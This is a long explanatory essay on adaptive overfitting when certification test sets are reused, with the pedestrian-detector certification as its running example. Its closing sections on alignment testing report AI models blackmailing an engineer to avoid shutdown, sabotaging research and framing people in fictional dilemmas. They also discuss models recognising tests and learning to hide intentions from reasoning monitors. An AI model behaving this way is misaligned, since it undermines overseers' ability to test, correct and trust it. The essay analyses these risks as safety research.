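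The bound is useless if the certifier hands over the images themselves. With 200 cases, it reaches 100 points at 573 bits, or about 72 characters of plain text, and beyond that it rules out nothing. An uncompressed colour image with a million pixels contains 24 million bits. A larger set would not have helped against the detector that memorised its 24 failures, because with 5,000 cases and 600 memorised failures its score would still be 12 points too high.

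### How many attempts one set can support

The bits revealed by successive reports add up. After ten reports that each name up to three of 50 categories, the limit on how much overfitting can inflate the score on 5,000 cases is about 10 percentage points, and the certifier needs a new set.

If the report is only "passed" or "failed", reuse does much less harm than this suggests. Every report before the first pass is "failed", so the developer can follow only one path through the attempts, and ten attempts involve only ten possible detectors. The certifier can therefore divide the 5% risk by ten, as it would with fresh sets, which again gives a pass mark of 191 out of 200. One set of 200 cases then limits the risk of a wrong certificate as well as ten sets would.

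The ten fresh sets are still better for good detectors, because if the one reused set is unusually hard, it stays hard at every attempt. A developer who resubmits the same detector to the reused set gets the same result, which also prevents a poor detector from passing by repeated luck. To give a detector with a true pass rate of 94% an 80% chance of passing on its first attempt, the certifier would need roughly 600 cases.

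Reports by category raise the pass mark for the second attempt more. If the first report could take 20,876 forms, the certifier has to divide the risk allowed for the second attempt by that number. With a 5% risk and 200 cases, the pass mark is then 197. A detector with a true pass rate of 94% would reach it about once in 540 tests, while one at 99% would reach it 86% of the time. If the report can take more than about 71 million forms, or 26 bits, even 200 correct answers are not enough. With 5,000 cases and 20,876 possible forms, the pass mark is just under 92%, compared with about 90.7% for a first attempt.

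A similar reduction is possible when a developer keeps submitting new versions after a pass. In Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate procedure, an analyst may ask up to m yes-or-no questions about the hidden data, but the procedure stops answering after B "yes" answers. With m = 50 and B = 2, there are 1,276 possible sequences of answers, compared with about 10^15 without the limit on "yes" answers.

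### Answers with added noise

A certifier can also protect the set by blurring its answers. Dwork and colleagues do this in their reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout. Applied to the pedestrian detector, it works as follows:

1. The developer measures the detector's pass rate on development data, and gets, say, 95%.
2. The certifier measures the pass rate on the hidden set and compares the two figures.
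3. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the certifier adds random noise, the certifier returns the developer's own 95%.
4. If they differ by more, the certifier returns the hidden score with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a budget fixed in advance.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the certifier stops answering.

A developer whose own figures are accurate learns only that they are accurate. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means replacing any single case in the hidden set would barely change the probability of any answer. A developer therefore can't use the answers to fit the detector to individual cases.

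Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label on both the training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. On the same holdout set, the classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

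This analyst checked thousands of attributes against the holdout set, far more questions than a certifier would answer in ten attempts. The experiment also used less noise than the proof requires. For ten questions, a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem's constants lead to about 4 million cases per unit of the budget.

Buchsbaum and colleagues adapt the method to a test that gives only a pass or a fail. The certifier counts the correct answers, adds two random numbers, and passes the detector if the total exceeds the required count. (The printed algorithm compares the total with the required rate, an evident slip.) A borderline detector may pass or fail by chance, but their theorem protects the others. It sets

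ε = α/13, β = (8δ/ε⁵) · (ln(8/δ))² · ln(2/ε), n = (2/ε²) · ln(8/δ),

where ε and δ now measure how well the noise hides each case. With probability 1 − 2β, every model with a true pass rate at least 2α above the requirement passes, and every model at least 2α below it fails.

For α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, n is about 6.1 million cases. The uncertain zone then extends 2α on each side of the requirement, which is ten points rather than five. With a 90% requirement, only a perfect detector would be sure to pass. Narrowing the zone to five points on each side takes about 26 million cases.

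Buchsbaum and colleagues emphasise that the number of models the certifier can test grows almost with the square of n. But the constant is so unfavourable that 26 million cases cover only two attempts, according to an inequality in their proof, and ten attempts would need about 90 million. Ten pass-or-fail answers without noise need about 2,100 cases for the same tolerance and confidence, even if we count every possible sequence of answers. Adding noise would reduce the number of cases needed only after far more attempts than any developer will make.

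### Coarse signals in ease.ml/meter

The system in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* relies on counting and adds no noise. Developers have full access to a validation set, while a separate group of labellers prepares a hidden test set. After each submission, the system computes the difference between the model's accuracy on the two sets and reports which of five ranges the difference falls into. A large difference is a warning that developers have overfitted the model to the validation set and should collect a new one.

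Developers state in advance how many models they will submit, and the system calculates how many hidden cases it needs. If each of ten submissions returns one of five possible signals, there are about 12 million models the developers could submit. The required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of this number, so for an error of one percentage point and 99% confidence, the hidden set needs 108,000 cases, compared with 380,000 in total for ten fresh sets. For the pedestrian detector, with an error of two points and 95% confidence, one set of about 25,000 cases would replace ten fresh sets totaling 75,000.

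A second version, the incremental meter, reports only the worst range so far. Because its signal never falls, only 3,002 models are possible, which reduces the number of test cases required from 108,000 to 66,000. But developers often can't tell how their latest model did. After the agreed number of submissions, the developers receive the old test set and the labellers prepare a new one.

The hidden set can also be smaller if two developers share it without exchanging information, because the numbers of their possible histories add instead of multiplying. A certifier could do this with competing companies, but would have to be sure they don't compare results.

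These figures describe a method that monitors overfitting. A certifier who reported only a range would still have to decide whether the detector meets the 90% requirement, and that decision also counts as feedback. The method also assumes that the operating distribution does not change, but a city may redesign its crossings while a set is in use.

### Approving changes to medical algorithms

Large hidden test sets are often impossible to collect in medicine. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, therefore look for a method that works with hundreds of cases. Several of these researchers work for the US Food and Drug Administration, which has considered letting manufacturers update medical software after release. In their setup, the manufacturer proposes a series of modified models, and the certifier tests each one on the same data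 and announces only whether it approves the model.

With 15 modifications, the possible sequences of approvals and refusals lead to 32,767 different tests. Dividing a 10% risk equally among them leaves about three in a million for each, so few good modifications would pass. Feng and colleagues recover some of this loss by recycling risk, which means that when the certifier approves a modification, that test's share of the risk passes to later tests. This is safe because the guarantee concerns the chance of making at least one wrong approval. A correct approval leaves its share of the risk unused, and once a wrong approval has occurred, later ones can't add to that chance.

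Two refinements use the fact that successive models tend to make similar mistakes. The first accounts for the correlation between models that the certifier has tested since the last approval. The second requires the manufacturer to describe in advance how it would update the model if it received no feedback. The certifier computes these hypothetical models and keeps their results secret. The closer the real submissions stay to the plan, the less strict the correction needs to be.

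Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tries to overfit. The original model was the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer changed the weights of irrelevant variables and, whenever the certifier approved a change, went further in the same direction. With 100 test cases and 50 modifications, a certifier who tested each modification at the 10% level approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. By the last modification, the certifier had concluded that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random positive case than to a random negative one.) Testing 50 modifications at 10% each would produce wrong approvals on fresh data too, so reuse does not account for all of the 75%. The methods that corrected for every possible history kept the error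 rate at or below 10%.

In a second simulation, a developer kept retraining a model as new data arrived, and most of the changes were improvements. With 800 test cases and 15 tests, dividing the risk equally led to two approvals on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and the two refinements raised it to 5 and 5.5. The final approved model had an AUC of 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with equal division.

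They also used intensive-care records to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, with 500 admissions as the reused test set. The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

These experiments suggest that a few hundred cases can support a series of decisions about whether one model ranks patients better than another. The pedestrian requirement sets an absolute standard instead of comparing models, and a detector close to 90% remains hard to judge with a few hundred cases, whatever the certifier does with the error budget. Manufacturers also learn nothing about why a modification failed.

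### Self-improving AI systems

Developers of self-improving AI agents have the same problem on a larger scale, because a program may propose hundreds of changes and test each on the same benchmark. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a method called REUSE, which reports only whether one of the proposed changes replaces the current system. They point out that withholding the scores is not enough, because the decisions also reveal information about the benchmark.

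In each round, REUSE compares up to K candidates with the current system and looks only at tasks on which the two give different results. If a candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these. The comparison in round t, after p earlier replacements, receives the error budget

α / [ t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ].

The first two factors keep the sum of the budgets at or below α even if the process never ends, so nobody has to fix the number of rounds in advance. The last two factors count the candidates and the possible histories. If there have been no replacements, as when a detector has failed every attempt so far, there is only one possible history.

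Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task that predicts the type of forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the experiment was repeated 30 times with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. With competing methods, up to 20.7% of the replacements failed to improve performance on separate data. With REUSE, none failed to improve it, and the final classifiers came within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitors. The results cover only one dataset and one language model.

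REUSE can miss real improvements, particularly late in a long search. Suppose α = 0.05, there are 10,000 examples, and the system has been replaced five times by round 100. Under REUSE's approximate formula, a candidate that differs from the current system on 5% of examples has to be about 2.2 percentage points better to replace it. With 2,000 examples, it would have to be 4.9 points better, which means outperforming the current system on nearly every example where they differ.

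*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) similarly counts possible acceptance histories for programming agents that collect skills. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) more cautiously freezes each candidate and then draws a fresh audit sample for it. Its guarantee does not cover unrestricted reuse of a fixed sample.

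### Reports on several categories

A certifier could limit overfitting by reporting only clear improvements, as in the Ladder, a leaderboard mechanism by Blum and Hardt that publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a sufficient margin. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports on several criteria. A detector that is worse overall may still be the best so far in low sun, and another may be the best at night. Each new record gives the developer more information about the hidden set.

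In the worst case, the number of test cases needed to track the best results provably grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k for k submissions. With a single criterion, it grows only with the logarithm of k.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting many random combinations of two models and using the feedback to assemble a final submission. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task if no earlier submission had beaten it on all tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap between scores on reused and held-out questions averaged 8.4 percentage points with task scores and 4.1 with overall scores. The attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 95% of trials with task scores and 49% with overall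 scores.

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would run into the problem. A certifier who allows ten attempts and reports results in coarse bands can still rely on the description-length bound, but the certifier has to count the bits for every category, even those where nothing seems to have changed.

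### Informal leaks and rare hazards

All of these methods assume that the certifier knows everything the developer has learned about the set. Suppose an engineer who works for the certifier mentions to the developer that most failures came from two crossings. The remark was unplanned, so nobody can say how many other messages the engineer might have sent. The certifier could add an allowance for such remarks. With 5,000 cases, an extra 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages, would raise the limit for a one-word report from 1.9 to 4.2 points. But the allowance protects the decision only if the leaks stay within it, and a single leaked image would exceed it many times over.

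Technical measures can close some of these routes. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose secure multi-party computation, in which several computers evaluate a model on test data without revealing the data to the model's owner or the model to the data's owner, though this can't stop people from talking to each other. In their trial, three servers took 15.4 seconds to apply a model of 32 small decision trees to loan data. The time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data, so a neural network tested on thousands of images would take far longer.

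Even without leaks, the guarantee applies only to the average over the operating distribution. For the 25 low-sun cases in the set of 200, the same formula with a one-bit report gives a limit of 27 points, so a high score on them would prove little. Rare hazards, such as a person lying on the crossing, still need a separate test, as they do with fresh sets.

Limited feedback may keep a dangerous fault hidden, because a certifier who reports only "failed" can't mention it. The certifier could list serious hazards before the test and allow itself to report whether the test exposed each one. A list of ten hazards adds ten bits to the report. With 5,000 cases and a report that can name up to three of 50 categories, this raises the limit from 3.6 to 4.5 points. If the test exposes a serious hazard that isn't on the list, the certifier should disclose it anyway and retire the set.

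## How large overfitting to a reused test set is in practice

Researchers disagree about how far a score on a reused certification set usually exceeds the true pass rate. The bounds on reuse only limit how large that gap is likely to be. Some researchers cite public benchmarks that developers have reused for years without much visible harm, while others cite models that do far better on test cases they have trained on.

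These findings are compatible because they come from different situations. In the first, developers chose between models by their test scores but kept the test cases out of the training data. In the second, the models trained on the test cases. A certifier who reports only "failed" puts the developer in a position like the first, while one who hands over the 24 failed images allows the developer to train on them.

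### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Both had been heavily used for nearly ten years by 2019. Anyone can download the images on which researchers report their scores, and researchers often tune their models on them. Fregonara and colleagues list several well-known programs that do this, including the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The example tests the model on these images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that scores best.

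In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of reusing the same test sets had led to adaptive overfitting. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same source as the original. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. Then they ran existing models on the old and new images.

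Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point either way, so the rest had to come from adaptive overfitting or from a difference between the old and new images.

To separate these two causes, Recht and colleagues compared earlier and later models. Later models lost less accuracy on the new images. Overfitting should have had the opposite effect, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The ranking of the models also stayed almost the same.

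Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked crowd workers whether each candidate image showed the object in its label, and recorded the share who said yes. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points when they chose images with about the same share as the original ImageNet set, but rose by 2.1 points when they chose the images with the highest shares. All these images had correct labels, so a small change in the selection rule moved the scores by 14 points.

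Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a bias in how the replication matched new images to old ones. After remeasuring the workers' answers and correcting for the bias, they explained all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop. The remaining points leave little room for adaptive overfitting, which is only one of their possible causes.

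The comparison can't completely rule out overfitting. Even without overfitting, a harder test can spread the best models further apart, because models close to 100% on an easy test have little room to differ. This could hide a small amount of overfitting in the later models. Recht and colleagues also point out that overfitting might have caused roughly the same drop in every model's score, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

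Researchers who compare models may not mind such a uniform loss, but a certifier with a fixed requirement would. One CIFAR-10 model scored 93.5% on the old test and 85.2% on the new one, so it would meet a 90% requirement only on the old test. Recht and colleagues believe the drop occurred because the new test is harder, even though they set out to copy a documented procedure. If they are right, a certifier who draws a fresh set could also end up with a noticeably harder test.

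### Why similar models overfit less

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the effect is mild because models tend to be right and wrong on the same images. Across 66 ImageNet models, any two were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average. If models with those accuracies made their errors independently, the figure would be 62%. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so about a third of the test set did not distinguish between them.

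Developers overfit by finding a model that happens to suit the particular test cases, and this happens more slowly when the models they try are similar. Suppose two detectors give the same result on 99% of all traffic scenes. If the first one's score is close to its true pass rate, the second one's probably is too, because their results differ on only 1% of scenes. Trying a hundred such detectors is therefore much less likely to turn up one that scores well by luck than trying a hundred unrelated ones.

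Mania and colleagues calculate how many models developers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still have a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. A standard calculation gives about 257,000 models, and accounting for similarity between the models gives about four times as many. Both figures assume that developers fix the models in advance. Similarity also helps when each model depends on earlier scores, as long as all the models developers might produce resemble one another.

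Similarity between detectors makes it unlikely that a developer will find an overfitted one by trial and error, but it gives no protection once the developer has the test cases and can build one from them. The detector that memorised the old detector's 24 failures scores 12 points higher on the certification set, yet the two agree on practically every scene in traffic. They disagree only on the 24 images that the developer used to build the new detector.

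### Evidence from competitions and tuning experiments

Competitions avoid the main difficulty of the ImageNet study, because their organisers don't have to recreate a test set years later. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, splits its hidden test data into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part while they work, and the private part decides the final ranking. A 2019 analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, cited by Allouah and Duchi, found little evidence of severe overfitting.

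*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception, a particle-physics competition with almost 2,000 participants in which the team leading on the public part of the test set finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. Its results peaked sharply on the public data but not on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows more competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, but it chose them for the size of the gap, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

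Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly. For each of five benchmarks, they took eight model designs and trained each design with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then compared the test score of the model that did best on separate validation data with that of the model that did best on the test set. They repeated this 30 times per design, training 36,000 models in all.

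| Benchmark | Average gain from choosing by test score | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D, simplified digits | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% |
| MRPC, recognising paraphrases | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% |

The ranges cover the eight designs. Cases with no gain almost always occurred because the same settings had won on both sets. The ranking of the designs hardly changed, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is much smaller than worst-case theory predicts. They also warn that each figure covers a single search, while a public benchmark accumulates the effects of many searches.

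The gain was about ten times larger on the two small benchmarks, each with about 4,000 examples in total, than on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also warns about small test sets, where a weakness in the Ladder, the leaderboard that publishes only clear improvements, leads to severe overfitting.

According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 unrelated programs would each solve half of such tasks on average, the best would score about 69 out of 100 by luck. Real entries resemble one another, which would reduce this effect, but nobody can tell from the scores alone by how much.

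*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a large 2025 reanalysis of experiments in which developers tuned settings. The reanalysis found that overfitting was common and usually mild, but sometimes severe. This fits the other results. When developers see only scores and the test set is large, overfitting usually amounts to a fraction of a point, but a small test set or a determined competitor can make it much worse.

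### What happens when models train on the test cases

Training on test cases can have a far larger effect, as with the networks that memorised their own test data. Two experiments from 2026 examined how the effect varies with the amount of exposure and whether it carries over to related questions.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the problems. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. Adding more unrelated training text weakened the effect.

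Likewise, 24 failed images among tens of thousands of others may have little effect until the developer repeats them or gives them more weight.

Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. The models solved almost none of the altered problems, no matter how many copies of the originals they had been trained on, so their high scores came from memorization. But the models were tiny by current standards, and those trained without the test set could solve almost no problems either. So the experiment doesn't rule out that a more capable system would learn something general from its failures.

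*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure by training two versions of each model and exposing each version to a different half of the test. Each question therefore had a control, the version that hadn't seen it. This design avoids comparing seen questions with different, unseen ones, which can mislead because the seen questions may be easier.

The test had 2,048 families of programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each family is one task in three wordings, with four possible values for a missing part of the program. Only one value makes the program pass all its hidden checks. The task includes a code, and a private list links each code to the correct value. Nothing in the task reveals that link, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

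Singh used two language models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and programming language, he trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. He trained adapter A on the answers for half of the families and adapter B on the answers for the other half, repeating every training record 32 times. Each family's answer was therefore in the training data of only one adapter, and both adapters had the same amount of other training.

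| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

All four effects are statistically clear, but even the largest is modest for a model that has trained on the answers. A model that knew 14% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about as well as the exposed Gemma did on SQL. The effect sizes also depend on how much Singh scaled down the adapters' influence during the test, which he did by factors between 0.28 and 0.44. He trained only one adapter for each half, so the results don't show how much the effects would vary if he repeated the training.

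The effect persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when he renamed the tables and fields in them (2.8 to 5.6 points). He kept the code and the correct value the same in all three wordings, so a model that had memorized the link between them could reuse it. The result therefore doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models failed every kind of altered problem. It shows that exposure can raise scores even on a reworded test, but not that the models had become better programmers, since the design gave them no skill to learn that would help with an unseen code.

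A certifier who replaces the wording or background of a leaked case may therefore still be measuring memorization. For the pedestrian detector, an example would be photographing the same person at the same crossing in different weather. But real failures usually have causes that a detector can learn to handle, such as glare, so some of the gain from training on them may be genuine, though neither experiment measures how much.

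### How far the evidence applies to certification

The ImageNet and Kaggle results come closest to certification with one-word failure reports, but certification sets are often much smaller. On a set of 200 cases, even an untuned detector with a true pass rate of 90% scores between 89% and 91% less than half the time.

Small gains that a researcher comparing models could ignore also matter more when a requirement has a fixed pass mark. The figures for MNIST-1D, adjusted for a set of 200 cases and a detector near 90% accuracy, suggest that choosing among 30 versions by their exact test scores gains roughly one to one and a half points, or two to three extra correct cases. This is a rough extrapolation from a different task. For a detector that is exactly 90% accurate, two extra cases would raise the chance of reaching the pass mark of 188 from 3% to about 9%, and three would raise it to about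 14%, so a certifier would wrongly pass several times as many borderline detectors.

An average score is a poor measure of rare failures. Memorising the image of the person lying on the crossing barely changes the overall score, but it turns the only result on that hazard from a failure into a success. None of the studies of reused benchmarks or competitions looked at failures this rare, and their reassuring results don't apply to a separate requirement for such a hazard.

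Developers also have more to gain from a certificate than most researchers have from a slightly better benchmark score, though competition entrants seek prizes and AI companies advertise their results. How much developers can exploit scores alone depends on the test. In Allouah and Duchi's attack using overall scores, the final model led on the reused questions but not on others in 0.8% of trials on one benchmark and 76% on another. A limit of ten attempts would rule out such an attack, but a developer who had the failed cases could still memorise them in one attempt.

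Reporting only failure categories to the developer falls between the situations that the two kinds of evidence cover. The developer can't memorise an image, but fixing a fault that the set happens to over-represent can still inflate the score, as in the earlier low-sun example. The numbers in that example are invented, and no study described here measures the effect in real development. A certifier who reports categories and reuses the set would have to guess or rely on the theoretical bounds, which are probably too pessimistic.

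### An experiment with different failure reports

Researchers could fill this gap by randomly assigning developers to different failure reports and testing their repaired systems on a fresh set. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy compared different kinds of feedback to a language model, but did not test the results on a fresh set.

For the pedestrian detector, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Every team starts with the same detector, the same development data and the same time and computing budget.
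2. The organisers test the detector on a random set of 200 cases, drawing a different set for each team.
3. They randomly assign each team to one of three reports: the word "failed", a list of failure categories, or all the failed images with the correct answers.
4. The teams repair their detectors and receive a prize if they reach 188 on their own set, as a company would benefit from a certificate.
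5. The organisers then freeze the detectors and test each one on its old set and on 5,000 fresh cases.

The average difference between the old and fresh scores in each group would measure how much adaptive overfitting that kind of report causes, and the fresh score would measure how much the detectors had really improved. Both matter because a report that causes no overfitting is still of little use if it doesn't help people repair the detectors.

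Each team needs its own set because a shared one might be unusually easy or hard, which would skew every team's result in the same direction. Chance in drawing 200 cases is enough to move a score by about two points. If the difference between old and fresh scores varies by about three points from team to team, the organisers would need about 17 teams per group, or 51 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups. That would be expensive. AI agents that do machine-learning research, like those in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, could replace some of the human teams, although they may use the feedback differently from engineers. People lying on the road would again need a separate, staged test.

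Certifiers could collect weaker evidence during their normal work. Recht and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's creators could have split one large collection at random and kept half hidden for years, but the researchers knew of no hidden half for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. A certifier could collect 400 cases, use 200 for every attempt and seal the rest until the last attempt is over. The final detector's scores on the two halves would differ by about three points by chance alone, so the certifier would learn little from one product. Results from dozens of products would show how much reuse inflates scores under the certifier's own rules.

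The randomised experiment would also show how much withholding the failed images hinders repairs. If teams given the images did no better on fresh cases than teams given only the categories, certifiers could keep the images secret without making the repaired detectors worse. If they did much better, withholding the images would protect the test but leave pedestrians less safe, so certifiers should release the images and pay for a new test set.

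## When the failed test is a test of alignment

When a detector misses a pedestrian in a test, it makes the same mistake the certifier wants to prevent on the road. In an alignment test, the certifier instead looks for signs that an AI system will deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against the intentions of its developers and users. The AI company Anthropic, for example, puts language models into fictional dilemmas in which they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The blackmail harms nobody, but a model that resorts to it in a story may do something similar in real use.

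If the developer trains the model on its failures, the blackmail may disappear while its cause remains. Testing on a fresh set would reveal that a detector had memorised its 24 failed images, but it may not reveal this problem. If the certifier writes 200 new dilemmas of the same kind, a model that has learned to behave well in such dilemmas will pass them all. Its score would be a valid estimate for those dilemmas, but the certifier wants to know how the model behaves in situations that look quite different.

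The certifier could draw cases at random from the model's real use instead. But to show with 95% confidence that a model deceives its users in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, it would need about 30,000 independent conversations with no deception. Some of the most worrying situations, such as a model working for weeks without supervision, may not have arisen yet. And a capable model might recognise a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's software did.

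### Discarding a failed model or training it to pass

A developer whose model fails an alignment test can keep training it until it passes, or throw it away and build another by a different method. AI safety researchers have discussed a simple example from 2025 that shows how much this choice can matter.

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and one in ten produces an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer discards every model that fails and picks another idea at random, it takes between five and six models on average to get one that passes, and that model still has only a 50% chance of being aligned.

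Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. The example assumes that a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make it pass, so training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, aligned or not, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. Unlike the 50%, this figure doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, because nobody can be sure which path training will take.

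The 50% depends on each idea succeeding or failing independently. Real training ideas come from the same community, and most use the same data and network designs. In the extreme case, either all the ideas work (a 10% chance) or none do (90%). If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance, and a model that passes after two failures has about a 1% chance. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will end up with an aligned one 10% of the time, the same as with no test. The certifier therefore needs an honest count of the discarded models, as it does when a developer keeps resubmitting a detector.

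The quality of the test also matters. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. More tests help if their errors are unrelated. With the original figures, a model that passed two such tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned, though the developer would have to build about eleven models on average to get one that passed both.

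Most developers choose their next idea by looking at why the last model failed, which gives them some opportunity to fit the next model to the test. In the studies of reused benchmarks, choosing between models by their scores usually caused little overfitting, but none of those studies tested for deception.

### When training on the test may be better

One reply to this example accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that developers should never train on an alignment test. It writes the chance of alignment as odds:

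odds that a passing model is aligned = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds that a model is aligned before the test.

The fraction measures how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and a fraction of 9 makes them even after the model passes. Training on the test usually lowers the fraction, but it may also make more models aligned in the first place. If the fraction fell from 9 to 3 while the share of aligned models rose from 10% to 25%, the two effects would cancel out. Any larger rise in the share would make training on the test the better choice. If training made the test useless, so that the fraction was 1, the developer would gain only if more than half of all models were aligned.

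It's hard to know whether training on a failed alignment test will do more to make a model aligned or to teach a misaligned model to pass. A misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, but training might also move it towards alignment. Timing may matter, because a weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour, and rewarding it for passing could give it good habits that last. A much more capable model might learn to fake instead. In the worst case, misaligned models become more likely to pass than aligned ones, for instance if the test rewards never admitting a mistake.

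A developer can discard models only if it can afford to train several, and a large training run may cost billions of dollars. A developer that can afford only one run has to care most about the chance that its one model is aligned. The reply suggests using a good test on cheaper trial runs to find which ideas produce bad models, then dropping those ideas. This improves the developer's list of ideas without training the final model on the test, but it relies on the cheap models failing for the same reasons as the expensive one.

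### Training against monitors of a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor this text for signs of cheating or deception. In 2026, researchers debated whether developers should train models to avoid what these monitors detect.

Supporters point out that all current alignment training relies on imperfect signs of good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a human or an AI judge. For them, the question is which signs to train on. A model may also handle high-stakes decisions badly if it has never trained on anything like them. If developers train against several very different monitors at once, learning to fool them all might be harder for a model than learning to behave well.

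Opponents reply that after such training, clean reasoning no longer shows whether the model has improved or has only learned to hide its intentions. Current models seem to need written reasoning for complicated plans, which makes it one of the best places to catch a model plotting against its developers. Opponents fear that developers will train on this reasoning to remove everyday faults, such as cutting corners in programming tasks, and so lose the evidence they need to detect the most serious ones. They want those who propose such training to show first that it's safe.

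There is some common ground. Several participants would train on some monitors and keep others for evaluation only. The reserved monitors must not share the training monitors' weaknesses, or a model that fools one kind will fool the other. Another proposal is to have the judge describe a detected fault in general terms, derive a principle from it and train the model on that principle. This resembles a failure report that lists categories of failure instead of individual cases. Even supporters of training on monitors may prefer not to release a model caught plotting.

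The debate leaves open which kind of training produces better models, but the opponents are right about certification. Once a developer has trained a model against a monitor, a good result from that monitor can't be the evidence for a certificate.

### What happened when Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas

Anthropic has tried training on close copies of a failed alignment test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it did not misbehave.

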